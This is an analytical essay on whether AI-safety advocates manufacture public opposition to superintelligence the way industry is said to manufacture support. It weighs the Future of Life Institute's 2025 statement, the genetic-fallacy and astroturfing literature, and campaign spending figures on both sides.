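# Do AI safety advocates manufacture public opposition to AI, as industry is said to manufacture support?

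## The objection and the test of public support it attacks

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are trying to build it. A coalition of scientists and public figures wants governments to forbid that work until certain conditions are met, including strong public support for it. Critics of the public support condition, the public buy-in test, argue that philanthropists, pollsters and advertisers who fear AI spend money to make other people fear it, just as companies spend money to make people welcome it. They conclude that the test would measure little more than which side had campaigned better. This argument can be called the symmetry objection because it treats the two campaigns as equivalent.

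### The Statement on Superintelligence

The test comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release under a later date, gives the statement's one operative sentence in full. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public gives it "strong public buy-in".

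The statement's preamble defines the AI to be banned as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and explains why he signed. The press release uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks", which would make the ban apply to a system sooner.

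The unusually varied signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 names by the end of the month in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and its website showed 134,015 by June 2026. Because people who sign an open letter select themselves, these totals show the breadth of the coalition but very little about the public at large.

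Two earlier open letters appeared in 2023. In the first, the same institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the second, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the second letter. Neither letter made anything conditional on public support.

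Public support and scientific agreement on safety are separate conditions because they settle different questions. Scientists can judge whether a system will stay under control, but they have no special authority over whether people should want to live alongside it. Some of the harms in the preamble, such as economic obsolescence and loss of dignity, could follow from a superintelligence that works as its builders intend. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports a comment from the launch in which Bengio made the same distinction. He said that researchers must work out how to design systems incapable of harming people, and that the public must also have "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this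 is OK."

The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public support before the prohibition can be lifted. The symmetry objection challenges only the requirement for public support, so even if it succeeded completely, the requirement for scientific consensus would stand.

The signatories left "strong public buy-in" undefined. They did not say what share of the population had to agree, in which country, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would measure it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the Statement, complained that any version explaining how it would work in practice would be unpleasant to sign, though his main worry was the safety condition and the global authority he thought enforcement would need. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or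 "labour". His answer is a good defence of a declaration of principle, but it helps less with a legal test, which somebody would eventually have to apply.

The institute published a national US poll with the Statement. In the poll, 64% of adults agreed that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. So one organisation wrote the test, gathered the signatures and supplied the first polling on the subject. Campaign groups often do this, and the symmetry objection is about this kind of arrangement.

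### The charge against industry, and the reply

Critics of the AI companies accuse them of manufacturing support. They say firms that stand to profit from AI, along with their executives and investors, pay for advertising, lobbying and election campaigns that make the technology look inevitable and its regulation look reckless, and that officials then mistake this promotion for public opinion. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) mentions "Silicon Valley-backed super PACs" that seek to minimise restrictions on the industry. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalls hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at everything), because angry people might not let the company build it. His recollection is weak evidence,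 and wanting to persuade the public does not prove deceit.

The reply is that safety advocates do the same. They also have rich backers, commission polls, pay for advertisements and fund people who advise legislators. The argument is that if legislators should discount enthusiasm that OpenAI's investors paid for, they should equally discount alarm that a Facebook co-founder paid for.

"Manufactured" is a strong word to use about either side. It describes opinion produced by concealment, deception or simulated support. The standard example is astroturfing, in which a sponsor passes off a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Opinion that shifts because someone argued openly is not manufactured, even if the argument cost a lot to broadcast.

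### Who the campaigners are

Much of the money for AI-risk advocacy comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. AI-risk advocacy here means organised efforts to persuade the public or officials that advanced AI is dangerous and needs restricting. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention was an early favourite. Later, many adherents decided that advanced AI might destroy humanity and that preventing this mattered more, and a good number went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

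Two American legal forms also matter, mainly because donors can use them to hide their identity. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and, within limits, in elections. It generally need not name its donors publicly. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group as the donor, and the people who supplied the money may remain unnamed.

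Six organisations recur in the dispute:

- Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
- The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organised the Statement. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation.
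- Leading the Future is a super PAC that favours lighter regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) group tied to Leading the Future, and it advertises AI's benefits to the public.
- Innovation Council Action is a political group that supports President Trump's AI agenda.
- Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that supports AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress founded it, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson.

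The last of these makes it hard to separate companies neatly from their critics, because Anthropic, a leading AI company, has given it money. For the symmetry objection, an industry campaign is one that AI companies, their executives or investors pay for to win support for AI development or lighter rules. Anthropic's gift doesn't fit that definition because it funded the opposing side.

### How the reply developed

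The objection began as a complaint about access to officials. In the autumn of 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created this nonprofit the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected to the lack of disclosure. He thought routing the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to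 mask the link to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that his organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that appears to conflict with this. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document does not prove that applicants were screened for their beliefs.

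The critics in the article had a different objection from today's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms of existing systems, and that the licensing rules the network favoured would entrench the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. So in 2023 these critics saw AI-risk advocacy as serving industry. Two years later, a different set of critics saw the same donors as industry's opponents. Both groups complained of hidden influence, but they alleged different motives for it.

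Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, extended the criticism from a fellowship to a whole movement. In *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, an essay for the technology site Techdirt, she reported on the funding of the groups behind that year's two open letters. Most of the Future of Life Institute's money had come from Elon Musk, she wrote, and most of the Center for AI Safety's from Open Philanthropy. She called the wider network, which effective altruist funders had financed, a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" (x-risk is short for existential risk). In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), she also accused the movement of deception, quoting forum posts from as early as 2011 in which members advised one another to talk about poverty in public and leave AI for the initiated. The quotations are real evidence of concealment, but the members were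 playing down their worry about AI. A campaign to frighten the public would need to emphasize that worry, as the movement's leading voices were doing openly by 2023, on television and in front of legislators.

Her best-known judgement appears in *2024: AI Panic Flooded the Zone, Leading to a Backlash*, where she called AI-risk advocacy "not a grassroots, bottom-up movement, but a top-down movement" that a few billionaires finance. Her map of the field lists hundreds of organisations. Her account of who funds whom is well supported, since much of it rests on grants that the funders themselves publish. But her three essays follow money, letters, media appearances and bills, and none of them measures what the public thinks or whether anyone changed their mind.

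Others raised similar objections in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* covered the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries with money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and similar donors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, argued that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically".

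In November 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks, a venture capitalist who favoured light regulation, was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, including her estimate that a handful of donors had put more than $1 billion into the field, and cited polling in which people in China were far more favourable to AI than Americans. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, found him repeating the phrase in September 2026, when Trump was calling fears of AI a hoax.

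Sacks went well beyond his source. Weiss-Blatt had argued that a few donors built the organisations, which does not show that the organisations created the public's distrust. For the years up to 2025, there is some reason to doubt that they did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety donors had spent the previous decade, and hundreds of millions of dollars, trying to convince elite institutions, and that paying online creators to reach a mass audience was a change of strategy. Weiss-Blatt had already pointed to an exception, Open Philanthropy's grants to Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make animated explainers for a general audience. Still, most of the money Sacks had in mind went to researchers, think tanks and policy staff, whose work few voters see.

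An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg in response that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The spokesperson defended the grants but did not address whether they had changed what Americans think.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, came closer to the point. He called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believe, and Roytburg noted that the hundreds of entries on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. Adelstein also argued that the support of rich people is no evidence against a risk. That is correct, but it defends the truth of the warnings. Sacks was attacking the independence of public opinion, and a paid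 campaign can spread a true warning. More usefully, Adelstein said that the public's fears about AI mostly differ from the billionaires', because people worry more about cheating, bias and lost jobs than about extinction. If the donors' campaign had created the public's distrust, that distrust would probably reflect the campaign's concerns. Adelstein offered no figures on what the public fears, but his claim can be checked against polls.

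## Separating the claims inside the objection

Skaggs, Weiss-Blatt and Sacks made different complaints, and the symmetry objection joins complaints like theirs into one argument with four steps:

1. Cause: AI-risk advocacy produced much of the public's opposition to superintelligence.
2. Parity: The advocates' resources and tactics are comparable to those of industry campaigns.
3. Hypocrisy: Advocates who complain that industry shapes opinion are therefore inconsistent.
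4. Invalidity: The public buy-in test is therefore worthless, because its result would reflect campaigning and not what people want.

To show that advocacy caused opposition to AI, a critic has to show what opinion would have been without it. Polls from before the campaigns would help, as would comparing people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not, or countries where advocates spent heavily with countries where they spent almost nothing. Grant records like those Weiss-Blatt collected don't provide this evidence. The size of the effect also matters, because an advertisement that moved opinion by two points would have caused some opposition but would not explain a majority.

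The claim of parity requires comparing like with like, such as advertising with advertising, and having similar records of each side's tactics. The charge of hypocrisy requires quotations that show what the accused objected to. Buying advertisements is inconsistent for someone who said that nobody should spend money to influence opinion about AI, but not for someone who objected to hidden sponsors and names their own. The complaint and the conduct also have to come from the same person or organisation, because a movement of hundreds of groups will nearly always contain one that condemns a tactic and another that uses it.

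Invalidity is the hardest claim to establish. It would require evidence that the test's result would still depend on campaign spending after people had heard both sides, and a view about what counts as consent, which a poll can't provide.

### Why one claim does not prove the next

The cause claim could be true even if the parity claim is false. Advocates might have changed many minds on a small budget, while companies spent ten times as much and changed hardly any. Parity would even count slightly against the cause claim, because two campaigns of equal size and similar methods that push in opposite directions should roughly cancel out. A large majority against superintelligence would then need some other explanation. An objector can add that fear persuades people more easily than hope, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

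Parity doesn't establish hypocrisy either, since that depends on what the advocates condemned. If some of them are hypocrites, the philosopher David Hitchcock's *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* defends the charge of hypocrisy as a fair move in argument, though one with a limited effect. In an example he takes from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing hares or trout for amusement, and the sportsman asks them why they eat meat. They now have to explain why killing for food is different from killing for sport, but he has not shown that killing for sport is acceptable.

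An advocate who condemns OpenAI's investors for buying influence should explain the grants that fund her own organisation. If she can't, her credibility suffers, but her inconsistency doesn't make superintelligence any safer or discredit poll respondents, most of whom have never run a campaign.

A critic who decides whether the fear is warranted only by looking at what caused it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive has no bearing on whether the position is right.

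Klement also explains why attacking a belief's origin rarely shows that the belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so a belief formed by consulting one lacks support but could easily be true. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to show that its source is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right. So rich backers are no evidence against a warning about AI, as Adelstein said, and company money is no evidence against a hopeful forecast. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of Nazi Germany's restrictions on smoking, which don't weaken the independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

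### When the origin of an opinion does matter

The objector can fairly reply, as Klement argues, that a belief's origins become relevant once somebody uses its existence as evidence. If someone argues that a moral theory must be true because so many people share the intuitions behind it, a critic may properly answer that culture explains those intuitions better. This doesn't show that the theory is false, but it removes one reason for believing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of the view that AI could cause human extinction, accepts the general point in *The Genetic Fallacy*, where he asks what could determine a belief's reliability if its causes do not.

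A buy-in test does use public opinion as evidence, but of consent rather than danger. The Statement leaves the question of danger mainly to scientists. A poll or vote has to show whether people agree to building superintelligence, and their agreement can be invalid because of how it was obtained. A patient who signs a form after a surgeon lies about the risks has not consented, even if the operation is a good idea. An objector can therefore accept everything Klement says about the genetic fallacy and still maintain that a refusal based on trickery gives a legislature little evidence of what people want.

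This is the strongest version of the objection, but the comparison with the patient also limits it. A patient's consent is still valid when the surgeon argues hard for an operation that her hospital profits from, as long as the surgeon tells the truth and discloses the hospital's interest. To discredit public opposition on these grounds, an objector has to show that advocates obtained it by something like the surgeon's lie, not just that they influenced people.

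### What "manufactured" can mean

The phrase "manufacture of consent" appears in *Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. He wrote that leaders often pretend to have "merely uncovered a program which existed in the minds of their public", and that leaders who believe this are usually deceiving themselves. In his account, the public has feelings, such as anger at high prices, that could lead to many different policies. Leaders choose a policy and connect it to the feeling. He thought the techniques for doing this were improving quickly, though he added that propaganda need not be sinister.

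Lippmann's account suggests splitting the claim that advocates caused the opposition into two claims, one about distrust of AI and one about policy. People may have distrusted AI for their own reasons, as Adelstein said, while the Future of Life Institute supplied the proposal to prohibit superintelligence. Evidence about where the proposal came from would then not settle where the distrust came from, or vice versa.

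Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, took a more cheerful view. He observed in *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928) that chiefs, kings and religious leaders had once made public opinion, and that now anyone could try. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he argued that every person or organisation depends on public approval and so has to engineer consent by studying the situation and applying tested methods. He called this "the very essence of the democratic process". Bernays thus believed in a kind of symmetry, and he took it as a sign that democracy was working.

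Bernays sold the service he was praising, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it. In *Propaganda*, he considered an alternative in which wise committees would choose people's rulers, clothes and food, but wrote that society had preferred "open competition". That is a fair defence of campaigning in general, but it covers only open campaigns, because the public can't judge a competition properly if some competitors hide who they are.

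Lisa Disch, a political theorist at the University of Michigan, gives the most thorough reason to doubt that any political opinion is free of outside influence. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, notes that political scientists expect governments to respond to what people want, but find that what people want depends on context. She faults the researchers' expectations, not the public. In her view, representation always helps form the preferences it reports. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she said that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. A representative they fully control is only a delegate, while a creative one will bring things out of them.

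If Disch is right, every political opinion is formed with somebody's help, including support for the child labour laws that Tegmark cited, so "manufactured" can only describe the kind of help. Objectors would then need more than evidence that organisations encouraged opposition to treat it as suspect, and advocates could no longer say that their polls simply measure what the public wanted all along.

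A sceptic may reply that this leaves no way to recognise manipulation. New Books Network's *Lisa Jane Disch, "Making Constituencies"* (2021), a summary of her later book, names that worry, along with voter incompetence and false consciousness. Disch judges legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly how far a political system prompts people to object to what others say on their behalf. The question then is whether anyone had a fair chance to challenge an opinion, rather than where it started.

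### Persuading and manufacturing

Four criteria can distinguish manufacturing opinion from persuasion: a hidden sponsor, false or misleading content, faked support, and suppression of the other side. Suppression counts as concealment because it hides the opposing argument. An investigator can check all four without knowing what the public would have thought if nobody had campaigned.

Companies hire firms to mobilise ordinary citizens, a business that the sociologist Edward Walker estimated was worth $1 billion a year in *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012). For his book *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), he identified 712 such firms that had operated at some point between 1990 and 2004, surveyed those that still existed, and interviewed people at twenty firms. The firms' client lists included about 40% of Fortune 500 companies and some citizen advocacy groups.

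Walker found that critics use "astroturf" for campaigns that offer incentives to take part, commit fraud, or masquerade as broad movements. He gives little weight to incentives, because most advocacy organisations offer some, and he notes that grassroots groups of all kinds tend to need wealthy patrons. He compares the label to a Rorschach test that people apply to their opponents. A definition from the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, quoted in CoalSwarm's *Astroturf*, also counts the recruitment of "uninformed activists". That is too broad, because, as Lippmann thought, many people who agree to any complicated policy will lack the time or background to judge it.

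A hidden sponsor misleads people about how independent a speaker is, even when the speaker is sincere. In 2010, Dawn Connor, a veterinary technology student at a for-profit college in Wisconsin, helped lead Students for Academic Choice. The group opposed a federal rule that would have cut off student aid to many such colleges, and it collected about 32,000 signatures. Walker reports that the idea for the group came from representatives of the colleges, whose trade association provided its website and first resources. Connor appears to have believed what she said, and many of the consultants Walker interviewed thought genuine belief was enough to make a campaign legitimate. But a legislator who thinks the students organized independently will give their petition more weight than one who knows its origin. Walker (2014) explains in *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* that companies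 seek out allies like these because officials discount a company's own managers and shareholders.

People can be paid by one side without hiding anything. A researcher who already feared AI might take a salary from a safety donor and say so, and an engineer might praise AI under her employer's name. The consultants also made the fair point that advocacy organisations may keep their donors secret too, so this criterion can count against 501(c)(4) groups on both sides of the AI dispute.

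Testing messages for their emotional effect is a hard case for the criterion of false or misleading content. Suppose a campaign tests ten true sentences about AI on focus groups and broadcasts the most frightening one. A company could do the same with its most hopeful sentence. Both sentences are still true, and choosing effective words is an ordinary part of persuasion. The choice becomes misleading if it leaves viewers with a false belief, for example if they think a laboratory experiment was a real-world event. Testing may even make the deception easier to prove, since the campaigners will have records of what viewers understood.

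Nobody can yet check forecasts that superintelligence would kill everyone or make everyone rich. People who believe either forecast may say so, but they mislead their audience if they claim more certainty than they have or conceal that experts disagree.

The clearest examples of simulated support involve supporters who do not exist or do not care. In 2009, Congress learned that an employee of a public affairs firm with an energy-industry client had sent a Virginia representative letters forged in constituents' names opposing climate legislation. Another firm offered protesters $20 an hour to rally for a television network that a cable company had dropped, and told them not to speak to the press. MyPoints, a shopping rewards programme, is harder to classify. It offered members 50 points for emailing Congress about medical benefits for the elderly. Some presumably cared about the subject, but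 an official who read the emails couldn't have known which.

According to Walker, most recruits usually agree with what they are saying and are not dupes. He compares the consultants' work to planting sod, which is real grass that grew somewhere else. But consultants approach the people most likely to say yes, so 10,000 sincere emails are very weak evidence of what people who weren't asked think. How much this threatens a buy-in test depends on the form of the test. Forged letters and hired crowds might fool a legislature that judges support by its mail, but a campaigner can't insert them into a properly drawn random sample.

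Suppression means preventing an audience from hearing the other side, so one-sided advocacy is not suppression. An advertisement for prohibiting superintelligence need not include the case for building it, as long as the companies can answer. Heavy spending is harder to judge. If one side buys ten advertisements for each of its opponent's, people can still hear both, but at some ratio they will effectively stop hearing the side with fewer, and it is not obvious what that ratio is.

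Withholding facts is a clearer case. Lippmann pointed out that the leaders of an organisation control access to its information, and recalled that France never published its casualty lists during the First World War. AI companies have a similar advantage because they hold the internal test results for their unreleased systems. Outside campaigners usually have much less to withhold. For Disch, this criterion matters a great deal because people can recover from a misleading advertisement if somebody with the facts is free to contradict it.

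A campaign can meet any of these criteria and still change nobody's mind. Walker found that deceptive campaigns often fail, partly because journalists and advocacy groups expose them. His evidence is limited because it relies partly on consultants' own reports of success and on a comparison of two corporate campaigns, and it omits deceptions that nobody discovered. Even so, the claim that advocates behaved badly and the claim that they caused the public's opposition need separate proof.

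## Comparing the two sides' money

The parity claim covers both money and tactics. A well-known attempt to compare the two sides' money in climate policy was badly flawed, and its mistakes are easy to repeat with AI.

### What went wrong in 2011

In April 2011, Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, published *Climate Shift*, a study of climate politics, after a bill to cap carbon emissions had failed in the US Senate. He argued that the environmental side had nearly caught up with its opponents' spending, which many environmentalists blamed for the bill's failure. By his count, supporters of a cap had spent $229 million on lobbying and opponents $272 million.

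Most of the supporters' total came from companies such as General Electric, which had joined environmental groups in a coalition for a cap. Nisbet counted each company's whole lobbying budget. Critics, including the climate blogger Joseph Romm, objected that these companies also lobbied on other issues, such as taxes and government contracts. Robert Brulle, a Drexel University sociologist who had reviewed the report, asked to have his name removed from it. Some supporters were also half-hearted. BP and ConocoPhillips left the coalition in February 2010, before the bill failed.

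Nisbet's method is partly defensible. American companies must disclose which subjects they lobbied on, but they report only one spending total for all of them, so he could not have looked up a better figure. His method also inflated the figure for the opponents' side. But inflating both figures doesn't make the ratio between them accurate, and his finding of near parity depended heavily on whom he counted as an ally.

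### What each kind of spending can do

Most safety money pays for research and policy work that few voters see, so a fair comparison has to sort spending by purpose. Technical grants pay for engineers' time and computing power, while policy grants and company lobbying target officials.

Voters are much more likely to have seen issue advertising, which is public messaging about AI itself and includes payments to online creators. They will also have seen election advertising, though an ad for a candidate may not mention AI. Journalism grants like the Tarbell Center's are harder to classify, because the stories may reach millions of people but the outlets' editors decide what to publish. Product marketing probably has the largest audience. Ads that promote chatbots for homework or holiday planning may make people like AI more or tire of hearing about it, but they don't argue for or against superintelligence.

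The two sides' money overlaps somewhat. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a YouTube creator describes a video that drew 10 million views. The video's warning was based on an experiment that Anthropic, an AI company, had paid for.

A comparison also has to separate money pledged, raised and spent, since press reports often list all three side by side. It has to count each dollar only once, too. If one foundation funds another, which funds a campaign, adding up all three budgets counts the same money three times.

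Money from crypto donors belongs in this comparison only if it was spent to influence AI policy. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, and some reports discuss their spending together. Fairshake campaigns about crypto rules, so its spending should be left out. The comparison should include the nearly $2 million that a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent supporting Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who wanted stricter AI rules.

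### The "more than $1 billion"

According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt's estimate of more than $1 billion covered efforts to study or mitigate existential risk. That category is much wider than propaganda, though Sacks called the donors' money "propaganda money".

In her essay for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt first counted $500 million from effective altruist funders since 2014, mainly Open Philanthropy, excluding work on nearer-term problems such as fairness and privacy. In a later post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she said that two summaries of the field's funding, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which is where the figure of "over $1 billion" comes from.

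The $665 million is essentially one 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Part of it serves as an endowment, according to the institute's *Finances* page. The billion-dollar total therefore combines grants that some organisations paid out over about a decade with a gift that another organisation received and has only partly spent. The institute's total spending in 2025 was equal to about 7% of the $665 million.

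Sacks did not say how much of the billion went to public persuasion, though some of it clearly did. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* lists three grants from Open Philanthropy to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt between 2021 and 2023. They come to $7.3 million, less than 1% of the total, and Kurzgesagt makes videos on many subjects besides AI.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns more than most organisations in the field, spent about an eighth of its 2025 budget on marketing and communications. If all of the $1.1 billion had been spent, with the same share going to outreach, the outreach total would be about $140 million over a decade. This estimate is probably too high, because so much of the field's money goes to research. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe the field as an elite-led project focused on technical problems, unlike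 mass movements such as those for the climate or animals.

Several other billion-dollar figures are easy to confuse. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the 2025 total for six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion, most of which must be the same money. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone in 2026.

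The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. It combines $5.9 billion already given with $37.8 billion publicly committed. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants for every cause it supports and $611 million in political donations, nearly all to Democrats. If a donor gave to both AI safety and Joe Biden's campaign, the total would include both gifts. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive and noted that the newspaper had quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining who funds his group.

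### What safety funders have spent

Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a count of $336 million for 2017 to 2024 combined. If these figures are roughly right, Coefficient will have committed more to AI safety in 2026 than in all earlier years together, so most of the money came after Sacks's complaint of November 2025 and can't explain the distrust he complained about.

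The largest grants Coefficient names are for research, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* forecasts that Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health. The grants are hard to reconcile with that forecast, perhaps because they are commitments, some of which cover several years.

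The Future of Life Institute is closer to a public campaign. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. They also show that 99% of its income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute has also offered to fund online creators' videos about AI safety, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to its application form. Its national advertising campaign began in February 2026, too late for these accounts, so its outreach spending for 2026 will probably be higher.

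Public First Action's money is harder to trace because the group need not name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). In the spring, Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, told the news site Axios that the group had more than $50 million in cash. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* also reported that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so at least $30 million came from undisclosed donors.

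*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Yet Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both can be true if the $10 million came from other donors. But a restricted gift can pay for a group's other work and free the rest of its money for elections, so the restriction achieves less than it seems to.

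*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives the broadest election figure for the safety side. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional and other races. The total includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) group, as well as personal donations from researchers. The $48 million slightly overstates the safety side's campaigning, because donations made directly to candidates are not the same as a super PAC's own advertising.

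### What industry has spent

Leading the Future is the best-documented industry campaign. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in independent researcher Molly White's tracker of election filings, shows that the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on races by December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These four donors supplied about 93% of the money, so a few rich people dominate this campaign's funding at least as much as they dominate the safety side's.

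The network announced in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but its super PACs' July filings showed about $76 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. The reported spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

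Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Sacks backs another 501(c)(4), Innovation Council Action, which plans to spend $100 million. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both back another super PAC focused on California's legislative races. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

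Companies also lobby. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Like Nisbet's figure, this total includes spending on other issues. Meta also lobbies about children's safety and privacy, and Alphabet about competition law, so the companies spent less than this on AI, though how much less is unknown.

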